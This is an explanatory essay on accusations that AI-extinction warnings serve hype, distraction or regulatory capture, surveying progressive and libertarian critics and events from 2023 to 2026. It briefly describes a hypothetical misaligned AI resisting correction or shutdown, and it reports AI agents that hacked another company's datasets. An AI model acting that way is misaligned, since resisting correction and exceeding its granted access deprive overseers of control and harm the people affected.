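# The claim that warnings of AI catastrophe serve industry hype and regulatory capture

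## What the accusation says

The heads of the leading artificial intelligence companies warn that their technology could lead to human extinction, yet they keep building it and ask governments to regulate it. Critics explain this by saying that the warnings are good for business. They argue that talk of catastrophe makes AI products look powerful, attracts investors, draws attention away from harm that AI already does, and justifies rules that shut out competitors. The accusation has circulated widely since 2023 and comes from both the political left and right.

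*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026, leaders of several frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models, called for limits on AI within hours of one another. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for mandatory risk assessments and for government power to block the training or release of a model. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, co-founders of OpenAI, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. VandeHei and Allen point out that most businesses fight limits on competition, and suggest that "maybe we should believe" the companies that beg for them, whereas critics see such requests as a reason for distrust.

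The companies have their own answer to the puzzle. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a careful developer who abstained would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI. A law would bind careless developers as well as careful ones. This position is coherent, but an executive would say roughly the same thing if the critics were right, so the statements alone cannot settle the dispute.

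### The basic terms

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. The second category includes outcomes that people would survive, such as permanently losing control of their own affairs to machines. Many of the warnings start from what researchers call the control problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to do what its makers want. A system that pursued the wrong goals and was better than people at planning and hacking might resist every attempt to correct it or switch it off. Other warnings concern misuse, such as someone building a biological weapon with a model's help. Many catastrophes would not be existential. Amodei has warned of a swarm of AI agents that takes over the internet and does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but humanity could recover from that. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and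 Acosta-Navas, 2024) notes that researchers who study AI's present harms also apply "existential" to threats against particular people or communities, but the dispute over the industry's motives concerns the fate of humanity as a whole.

Regulatory capture happens when rules or regulators are shaped to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, to the public's detriment. It can happen without bribery. A rule may be worth millions of dollars to a company but cost each member of the public only a few cents, so the company sends lobbyists and experts while the public ignores the rule. The economist George Stigler gave the theory its classic form in 1971. The winner is often an incumbent, a company already in the market, which gains if it becomes harder for others to enter. For example, before the United States deregulated its airlines, the Civil Aeronautics Board limited the business to a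 few carriers.

In AI, the policy most suspected of serving regulatory capture is licensing, which requires developers to get government permission before training or releasing certain models. Suppose that an application, including tests and lawyers, costs $10 million for every applicant. A company with billions in revenue could easily afford that, but a start-up with $5 million in the bank could not apply.

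Licensing also works poorly for open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download, run and modify. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can monitor its users and withdraw the model if a regulator objects, but nobody can recall a model already downloaded to thousands of private computers. However, open-weight models also compete with paid ones, so a rule against them would reduce competition for the companies selling access, whether or not it reduced any danger.

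### Three claims that people run together

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) rejects the whole accusation but usefully breaks it into parts. One is the hype claim, that warnings of catastrophe make AI seem more powerful and so attract customers and investment. As he describes the reasoning, a system smart enough to kill all humans "must be smart enough for your business workflow." Another is the distraction claim, that the warnings draw attention and regulation away from present harms, such as plagiarism or heavy water use. He considers the capture claim the most popular. It holds that AI companies use the warnings to obtain rules that protect incumbents.

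Each claim can be true without the others. If a company attracted investors by describing its models as extremely powerful while its lobbyists fought every AI bill, the hype claim would be right and the capture claim wrong.

The distraction claim does not depend on anyone making money. The technology journalist Karl Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, argues that the press's obsession with doomsday diverts attention from "a much deadlier reality", which is that regulators meant to serve the public interest no longer function. If Bode is right, the coverage diverts attention whether it attracts AI customers or frightens them away.

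David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on science and technology, makes the capture claim in objecting to Amodei's plan. He objects because the costs of compliance "are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", as VandeHei and Allen quote him, while the many firms that make small custom models could not absorb them. This objection doesn't depend on the other two claims, since it would be just as strong if the warnings had impressed no investors and legislators were already giving present harms as much time as they deserve.

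There is some tension within the accusation, which holds that warnings of extinction both keep regulators away from the industry and bring regulation on. Bristow and colleagues report that critics usually reconcile the two by arguing that executives ask for rules on hypothetical future systems, look responsible for doing so, and escape rules on "lesser" technologies, including the ones they sell now. That could happen, but a critic who argues this way must also show, from the text of particular bills, that the rules the companies favor would cost them little and their rivals a lot.

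The claims call for different evidence. The hype claim is about how investors and customers respond to frightening statements. Testing the distraction claim would mean checking whether present harms received less news coverage, research money and legislators' time as interest in extinction grew. Data on share prices would not help with that, and neither kind of data would show who pays for a licensing law.

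### A plan or a side effect

People who make the accusation also disagree about whether the speakers are sincere. In the intentional version, executives give warnings that they do not believe, or only half believe, because it is profitable. In the functional version, the speakers believe what they say, but the warnings still serve the industry.

Bristow and colleagues set out the functional version. They write that talk of existential risk makes a company's technology seem sophisticated, encourages investment, helps with recruitment by making the work sound important, and gives executives a leading voice in debates over regulation. News organizations also gain, because drama attracts readers. They therefore warn that well-meaning academics and civil society groups can promote corporate interests unintentionally. Some researchers who study present harms want those who study extinction to admit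 this, whether or not the danger is real. These mechanisms are plausible, but the support for them comes mostly from editorials, journalism and commentary, and Bristow and colleagues do not measure how much any company gained.

Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication who has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives, makes the accusation more pointedly in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Karpf thinks that Amodei's concern is genuine, but also that his proposals "all benefit Anthropic" and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. He notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown, and writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public."

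Karpf's reading falls between a deliberate plan and an accident. A chief executive may honestly fear AI and, without lying to anyone, be led by his interests to prefer the testing and auditing his company already does over other remedies. On this view, the right response is to examine the proposed rules with suspicion, though the warning behind them may still deserve a hearing.

What counts as a reply depends heavily on which version a critic holds. Alexander argues that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside, and that the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Both points are evidence against a deliberate plan, but they are much weaker against the functional version, since a professor's sincere alarm can help sell a company's product as easily as an executive's insincere alarm can. Alexander also argues that a plot of this kind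 would be "incredibly dumb." If that means the warnings hurt the companies more than they help, it threatens both versions, because the warnings would then not serve the industry, whatever anyone intended.

None of this shows whether the warnings are true. Karpf (2026) wrote in a newsletter essay, *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, that the alarm inside the AI companies "isn't just marketing hype", because the people who raise it believe it, but that their belief is no reason for everyone else to believe it too. A warning can also be true even if the people giving it profit from it. A manufacturer of smoke alarms profits from the fear of fire and may well exaggerate the danger, but the danger is real. Whether the speakers are sincere, whom their warnings benefit and whether the danger is real are separate questions, and people on both sides often treat an answer to one as an answer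 to another.

### How the charge spread

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter. It called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. The letter mentioned propaganda and job automation as well as loss of control over civilization, but other researchers objected that it gave too much attention to speculative dangers. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, was among those who said it amplified a "futuristic, dystopian sci-fi scenario" instead of addressing current problems.

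This was the distraction claim, the natural one to make at that stage. The capture claim fitted the letter poorly, because the signatories were asking the company with the leading model to stop. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance" about where a pause was needed.

The executives' role changed on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published its Statement on AI Risk. The one-sentence statement ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. More than 100 professors of AI signed it, but the press focused on the signatures of Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. Commentators soon suggested that the motive was public relations or regulatory capture. Gebru objected to hearing about such risks from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies." Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center,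 responded to the charge that the statement was a distraction by saying that societies can manage several risks at once, and he counted bias and misinformation among the urgent ones.

The statement contained no call for legislation, so on its own it is weak evidence of regulatory capture. Company leaders' calls for licensing in the same year gave the suspicion more support.

The accusation became prominent again in September 2026. Early that month Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning about existential risk. On 12 September Amodei published his call for the industry to slow down. Altman agreed within hours, and Musk and Hassabis backed the general direction. Almost immediately, Sacks told the companies to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells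 Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). From the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for thinking that AI needs no regulation, but also urged readers not to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Trump's own attack sounds similar but is a different accusation. He called the risks of AI a "hoax" and efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He said this conspiracy benefits China (Hsiao, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, 2026), which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the warnings enrich American AI companies.

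At the end of September, the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Their leaders repeated their appeals on 30 November. By then, VandeHei and Allen had found no new laws and no real enforcement, and Sacks was calling Amodei's latest plan obvious "regulatory capture."

People who make the charge include researchers and journalists on the left who study AI's current harms, as well as libertarians, investors, developers of open-weight models and Trump administration advisers who distrust regulation. The company leaders themselves reject it, as do most researchers who work on existential risk from AI and a number of prominent scientists with no stake in the companies.

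## The progressive critique: warnings as advertising and distraction

The suspicion that alarming criticism can advertise its target predates the current alarm about AI. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, published *You're Doing It Wrong*, an essay about the critics of social media. Shoshana Zuboff had argued in her book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* that companies such as Google and Facebook use personal data to predict and steer what people do. In the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*, former employees of such companies described the platforms they had helped build as machines for manipulating people. Vinsel objected that Zuboff and the filmmakers had taken the industry's sales pitch at face value. Facebook earns its money by telling advertisers that it can influence people, and he saw little evidence that its influence was as strong as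 critics feared.

Vinsel called such work criti-hype, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype," a definition that Richard Seymour revived in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). In rough outline, a company exaggerates what its product can do, and a critic accepts the exaggeration but turns the promised benefit into a threat. A claim that the product can persuade customers becomes a claim that it can control them. Readers who would discount a company's praise of itself are more inclined to believe someone who dislikes the company, so the product ends up looking stronger even though nobody has checked whether it works.

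Critics can gain from hype too. In NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, the education researcher Neil Selwyn summarizes a 2024 essay by Vinsel and notes that writing about hyped technologies brings citations, book contracts and research money. During the pandemic, for example, academics in his field published many attacks on software that monitors students during online exams, although most universities had not adopted it. Vinsel advises starting with what people suffer from and only then asking what part technology plays.

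Vinsel has applied the same standard to AI. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes him dismissing two writers on new technologies who "bloviate free of empirical inquiry." But people who borrowed his term "criti-hype" have changed its meaning. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, defines it as companies' use of exaggerated self-criticism to promote their technology. In Vinsel's version, people believe the critic because he has nothing to sell. An executive who warns about his own product is persuasive because he seems to be admitting something against his interest. Whether he is depends on how much the warning harms him. Vinsel did not need to ask that about Zuboff.

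In Jacobin, Seymour criticizes the alarm that followed Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on making AI do what people intend, publicly supported Coxon and put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Seymour does not doubt that both men are sincere, but he argues that their statements still present the work as supremely important and worthy of enormous investment. The danger even becomes a reason to keep building, as in Amodei's argument against abstaining. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) made the commercial point in *Fortune*.

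### Present harms and imagined ones

Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made one of the best-known statements of the distraction claim in their Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They start with harms AI already causes, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software. They also include harms from making the systems, in which companies take artists' work without paying and badly paid contractors sift through disturbing material so that chatbots will not reproduce it.

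Hanna and Bender argue that the extinction warnings rest on poor evidence. In their view, large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce fluent text without understanding it or reasoning. They compare the models to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that answers any question with a stock phrase, which the user then interprets. Much of the research that suggests otherwise comes from the companies. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training data, but it would not disclose the data, so outsiders could not check. Hanna and Bender call such work "junk science" and complain that people who warn of extinction cite it. Those warnings are criti-hype in Vinsel's original sense, because they draw on inflated claims from corporate reports.

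They still hold this view. In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) quote Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con*, which calls doomers and boosters "two sides of the same coin." They argue that both groups believe AI's development is inevitable and will produce something autonomous and powerful. Natasha Lennard (2026) similarly writes in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centers and AI weapons.

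Critics can call the warnings a distraction without despising the people who give them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks constant talk of the end of the world has made AI's actual harms worse. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) also defends Coxon against smears and credits him with revealing what people inside the companies think.

Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, is more concerned with who controls the technology. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she recalls asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI rather than climate change. Musk answered that climate change would not kill every human, whereas AI could. Gebru hears a "coded message" in such talk that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if they do not. That would explain why the same people promise both. She connects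 the recent warnings to defense contracts and to OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. But she also says that the companies are now using the danger as an excuse not to sell shares, so her explanation fits whether or not they sell, and neither outcome is evidence for it.

Gebru also makes a version of the capture claim. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accuses Musk, Altman and Amodei of marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying for self-regulation, so that nobody holds them liable under existing laws. The interview took place two days after the White House signing of voluntary standards. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) lists Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia among those present. Neither is known for warning of extinction, so a company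 evidently did not need to issue such warnings to get lenient treatment. Gebru and Sacks both call what is happening "regulatory capture," but Sacks fears rules that crush small competitors, while Gebru fears that the big companies will escape rules altogether. A strict licensing law would be evidence for his version and against hers.

### The argument to end all other arguments

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, traces the problem to the promise of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual tasks. It wrote in 2025 that AGI "has become the argument to end all other arguments." If a future invention will solve every problem, reaching it takes priority over everything else. The institute's example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate. He argued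 that people are not organized to solve climate change, so the best hope is to build more data centers and let AGI solve it. Unlike earlier promoters of technical fixes, promoters of AGI do not have to show how their fix would work, because they can say that AGI will figure it out.

The promise also keeps money flowing to the few companies that can afford enormous amounts of data and computing power. AI Now cites a precedent from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI. The program failed to meet even its own goals.

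According to the institute, warnings of extinction often have the same effect as the promises. They portray flawed systems as all-powerful and encourage the idea that the United States must keep them from China. They also reduce a wide debate to whether to speed up or slow down. In that narrower debate, engineers count as the experts on everything, and nurses lose their say over how hospitals use AI. The point about expertise is strong because it would hold even if AGI were close. The institute also says that the warnings lead more people to adopt AI, but offers no data.

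### The tobacco comparison

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that when AI executives proclaim harm that has not happened yet, politicians put off dealing with documented harm. Kayser-Bril, who writes for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, compares this to the tobacco industry's strategy. In December 1953, executives of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York, worried that scientific findings would lead the government to curb smoking. They chose to ask for more research rather than fight the findings directly, and other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that the cigarette makers achieved the same delay by the opposite method, casting doubt on harm that had already happened, and points out that not even the nuclear industry advertised its potential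 for catastrophe.

His evidence is mostly a sequence of events. In 2021 the European Commission's documents on AI risk did not mention the collapse of society. In spring 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, industry figures signed the pause letter and the extinction statement. That September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement's words, then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Later she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

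The sequence fits both his theory and others. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, changed what politicians thought AI could do, and European leaders had economic reasons to lighten regulation. The law also still addresses present harms. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) note in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that since August 2026 the Act has required AI providers to mark AI-generated content.

The comparison is weakest on what the executives knew. Cigarette companies became notorious because they publicly cast doubt on what their own research had shown. Kayser-Bril has no comparable evidence that AI executives privately think their products are harmless. He also concedes that a secret plan is unlikely. He writes that the executives more probably saw how powerful the story was and pushed ahead with it, while politicians and journalists found it easier to relate to than statistical bias.

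He is more convincing about the double standard. In a recent trial, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addiction. Google owns YouTube and DeepMind, whose chief executive signed the extinction statement. So Google asks for more proof that it harms its users, while one of its leaders warns of a catastrophe for which the evidence is necessarily less direct.

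### A bubble, deep hype and a panic

Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, also expects an AI crisis, but thinks people will cause it by overestimating the technology. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, he is particularly frustrated with politicians who distrust Silicon Valley but still accept its predictions. Senator Bernie Sanders published a report warning that AI could replace 97 million jobs, a figure his staff obtained by asking ChatGPT. Sanders later told the Senate that superintelligent AI might threaten the human race. Scherer thinks politicians who accept that a transformation is imminent have already agreed to debate on the industry's terms.

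He considers the financial danger much more concrete. He expects large technology companies to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, increasingly with borrowed money, and eight companies heavily exposed to AI make up nearly 40 percent of the value of the S&P 500. Many data center loans come due within a few years. If AI takes fifteen years to transform the economy, that will be too late for borrowers who must repay in five. A crash could therefore happen even if AI eventually does what its makers promise.

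Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, explains why expectations might survive so long without results. Ordinary hype surrounds a particular product and fades when the product disappoints. Deep hype promises to transform civilization at some undefined time, so hardly anyone can check it now. Vague definitions and shifting dates for AGI protect the promise from failure, while both hope and fear keep attention on it. Belsunces Gonçalves counts extinction among the "wishful worries," a term from the technology historian David Brock. Schneier on Security (2023) quotes Brock's definition, "problems that it would be nice to have." It is more flattering for a company to have a product that is too powerful than one that doesn't work. But some of the forecasts Belsunces Gonçalves lists do have dates. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI an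 even chance of arriving by 2028, a forecast people will soon be able to judge if they can agree on what AGI means.

Luccioni and LaCroix describe the alarm about AI as an inverted moral panic. In the sociologist Stanley Cohen's classic account of moral panics, the press and the authorities exaggerate the threat from a marginal group, such as a youth subculture. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that powerful AI executives spread fear of an imaginary version of their own products. They think this fear works as marketing, and that protesters can unintentionally help by attacking "AI" as though it were a single creature with a will, when the word covers everything from chatbots to small programs that detect breast cancer. They add that licensing and similar rules may protect the leading companies, depending on how the rules are designed.

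The idea explains how opponents of the industry might strengthen it. But a moral panic is by definition out of proportion to the threat, so using the word "panic" assumes that the threat from AI is exaggerated, which the idea's proponents need to prove. If the threat is large, the same behavior by the same executives is not a panic.

### What the critics want instead

Most of these writers want more regulation of AI, aimed at different things. Gebru wants courts to hold companies liable under existing laws. Luccioni and LaCroix list relevant ones, including laws on negligence, consumer protection, antitrust, privacy and copyright. Where existing law falls short, they prefer narrow statutes to a general law on "AI." They cite a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination in hiring and a British one aimed at models that generate child sexual abuse material. They also want stronger protection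 for workers, more say for workers in how employers use AI, and disclosure of how much energy the systems use.

Progressive critics disagree on tactics. Luccioni and LaCroix put much of their hope in teaching the public and politicians how the various technologies differ. In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Green (2026) considers education the wrong remedy, because people who understand a language model perfectly may still have no power over the company that runs it. He calls instead for organized movements to contest the industry's plans.

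A person who fears extinction could support almost everything on this list. The two sides disagree about priorities and about whether such laws are enough. Liability makes a company pay after it has caused damage, which suits defamation or wrongful death but not a catastrophe so large that nobody would be left to sue.

### When the capability is real

Criticism counts as criti-hype only if the claim it repeats is inflated. If a machine can do what its maker says, a critic who repeats the claim is giving accurate information, even if doing so also helps sales. Much of the progressive critique therefore depends on estimates of what AI can do, and several of those estimates now look wrong.

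Hanna and Bender argued in Scientific American that language models cannot reason and that nobody could verify whether they solve new problems. Unsolved problems in mathematics provide a way to check, because a solution that nobody has found cannot be in the training data. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong writer djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. The models can produce proofs, though whether they understand them is still open to debate.

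Scherer called the fear of mass job losses as speculative as the fear of extinction, partly because a study had found that AI made programmers 19 percent slower. That study tested tools from early 2025, and such findings quickly go out of date. On the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects, the best agent in October 2025 matched or beat a human professional on 2.5 percent of the projects. Anthropic (2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported 41.3 percent. An agent that fails on most projects is not about to replace the workforce, but the threat to freelancers is no longer speculative.

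Greater capability also makes present and future harm harder to separate. CyberScoop (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency described them as faster and cheaper than before rather than new in kind. This harm is happening now, and it comes from systems that work well, unlike the harm from faulty systems that Gebru and Hanna mostly describe.

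None of this shows that AI will kill everyone. Seymour's main objection in Jacobin, which doesn't depend on how capable the systems are, is that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. He says researchers describe its regular behavior as a goal because that helps them predict it, then treat the description as a real cause that could produce new goals, such as avoiding being switched off. That is a fair warning about loose language, but a thermostat heats a room without wanting to, and a system that reliably acts as if it had a goal might do damage whether or not it has one.

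In July 2026, AI agents developed by OpenAI went online to examine datasets hosted by another company, Hugging Face, in what became known as a hacking incident. Luccioni and LaCroix complain that talk of "rogue" agents presented a corporate security failure as a quirk of the technology. They are right that OpenAI is responsible for its software. But a company can be at fault because it failed to control its agents, and people who warn about loss of control are worried about that failure.

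Some of the critique holds despite all of this. Scherer's argument about debt works even if AI is transformative but slow. Green goes further and argues that hype is harmful "not because it misdescribes AI" but because it entrenches the industry, concentrating power and leaving the public without a say. His argument does not depend on what AI can do, but it also gives no reason to disbelieve the warnings.

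Some writers on the left have begun to abandon the emphasis on exaggeration. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer argue that calling AI a con or a bubble "falls woefully short" while big tech allies itself with the far right and a job crisis unfolds. Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (*The Nation*, 2026) takes the warnings themselves seriously, telling readers to be afraid and calling for aggressive regulation.

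## The libertarian critique: safety rules as protection for incumbents

Most progressive critics fear too little regulation, but libertarian critics fear that the largest companies will shape laws to keep competitors out. Their argument rests on economic theory decades older than ChatGPT.

### Why a company might want rules

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually seeks out its regulation rather than resisting it, and that the regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit." He allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but thought them rare.

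Stigler's account of oil quotas shows why a company might prefer rules to money. By limiting imports, the American government raised the price of petroleum products and cost the public about $5 billion a year. He thought the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive. But a cash subsidy would have drawn in new refiners to claim a share, while the quotas kept the gains with existing ones. He proposed that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. Trucking companies, for example, needed federal licenses. The freight they carried grew greatly, but the number of carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to under 16,000 in 1959.

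Rules that look like safety measures can also restrict competition. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. A 14,000-pound load wears the road just as much however many stations the truck serves. Still, Stigler found that states with better highways generally allowed heavier trucks, which suggests that legislators also cared about road damage.

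Later economists softened the theory. An article in ProMarket, a publication on competition and regulation, lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's paper. Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's work, accepts that a rule can benefit the public and still weaken competition. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), one of his examples is the requirement that manufacturers prove new drugs safe and effective, which large companies can afford much more easily than small ones. Peltzman's version fits AI better because it allows for a safety rule that is both useful and unfair.

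### Bootleggers and Baptists

In Stigler's theory, the public mostly ignores such rules. The economist Bruce Yandle noticed that many people campaign for them. In 1976 he joined a federal council on wages and prices to review proposed regulations. He recalled in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that he had expected to teach the regulators some economics, but many of them already knew it. More surprisingly, some of the regulated companies were afraid that he would get rid of costly rules.

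His explanation took its name from two groups that supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought it wrong to drink on the Sabbath. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws removed their legal competition for a day. Lee points out in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* that the bootleggers' financial interest might not have been enough to get a ban passed. Legislators could hardly campaign on enriching bootleggers, and the Baptists' religious argument gave them a reason they could use in public.

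Yandle's 1999 paper *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* returned to the idea and argued that passing regulation requires both moral appeals and campaign contributions. The believers supply a justification that voters accept and watch for violations once the law is in force, while the profiteers supply money and lobbying.

His best case is the Clean Air Act of 1977. Congress required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, expensive devices that remove sulfur from exhaust gas, even if the plant burned low-sulfur coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of high-sulfur coal in the eastern United States, because a plant that had to buy a scrubber anyway had less reason to buy cleaner coal from the West. On their own, the eastern producers would have been asking Congress to protect dirty coal. The environmentalists might have won a cheaper rule without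 them, one that limited pollution and let each plant decide how to comply.

In the early 1990s, rules to protect the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but lumber prices soared and the company's quarterly profit rose 81 percent. It also employed biologists to look for owls on other people's land. In 1998 corn growers defended a threatened ethanol subsidy by borrowing an argument from environmentalists, presenting the fuel as a remedy for global warming, and Congress kept the subsidy.

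Yandle stresses that bootleggers care about the details of a law. Baptists might have supported a ban on Sunday drinking, but bootleggers would not, because they wanted to "limit competition, not intake." He therefore looks for provisions such as stricter standards for new plants than for old ones, or a requirement to use a particular technology.

### Who plays which part in AI

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied the model to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), published in June 2023, a week after the extinction statement. He used the example of Prohibition instead of Sunday closing. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens society or humanity: "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it." His Bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money in a cartel of government-approved AI vendors, protected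 from start-ups and open-source software. He adds that a cynic would count some apparent Baptists as Bootleggers, because universities, think tanks, activist groups and news outlets pay them to attack AI.

Andreessen expects the Bootleggers to win because they are "cynical operators" and the Baptists are "naive ideologues." His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail." He says the big banks co-opted the law and are now much larger. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate A.I.* (Confino, 2023) describes a podcast interview in which he predicted that an AI company would need "fleets of lawyers" to stay in business. A spokesperson for his firm would not say which big companies he meant.

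Dodd-Frank supports only part of this. Peltzman, too, thinks its costs drove many smaller banks out of business, so the law did favor large ones. But that doesn't show that the large banks designed it for that purpose, and they had also grown by taking over failing rivals during the crisis.

Andreessen concedes that attacking people's motives isn't enough, and he also argues that the warnings are false. He writes that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it will no more come to life than a toaster will. He also asks what evidence could prove the warnings wrong. The strength of these arguments doesn't depend on whether any company stands to gain from regulation.

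Andreessen also questions the motives of people who build AI and warn about it. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, who led the development of the atomic bomb, that some people "confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." This is a version of the hype claim. He also says that professional AI safety researchers and ethicists are "paid to be doomers." Discounting arguments because someone is paid to make them would disqualify too many people, since think tanks and investment firms also pay people to argue against regulation. The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs, who published an annotated copy of the Andreessen essay, followed its link for universities that pay people to attack AI and found a Stanford project that had identified many benefits of AI as well as some causes for concern.

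### Capture without a plot

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a more careful case. It accepts that many safety advocates are "undoubtedly sincere" and that some companies may share their concerns. But it argues that capture can still result, because compliance costs fall hardest on small firms and because legislators who do not understand AI depend on the industry's experts to write the rules. Economists call the first effect "raising rivals' costs."

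R Street also explains why AI companies would want protection now. Adjusted for quality, the price of generative AI has fallen by about 80 percent since 2023, and five or six companies have taken turns in the lead. A company that cannot keep its lead by building better models might try to keep it through regulation. The institute says its argument holds however large or small the risks are.

Instead of public rules, R Street recommends private governance, in which insurers and standards bodies compete to certify that models are safe. A certifier that approved dangerous models would lose its reputation and customers. That could work for ordinary product failures, but insurance, like liability, would not help after an existential catastrophe. Private governance can also involve incumbents. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI, one of the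 institute's examples of self-governance.

Yandle applied his own model to AI in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a government agency should license AI systems. Yandle thinks Altman may be both a Baptist and a bootlegger. The appeal "may well be altruistic—who can know?", but OpenAI would also gain by helping to set the standards that everyone else must meet. Yandle worries most about continuous collaboration between companies and regulators. In a regulatory "sandbox," for instance, companies try out new products under official supervision, and he fears they will learn what their competitors are developing and start to act like a cartel. He would apparently prefer traditional regulation with fixed limits, although he says it has its own problems.

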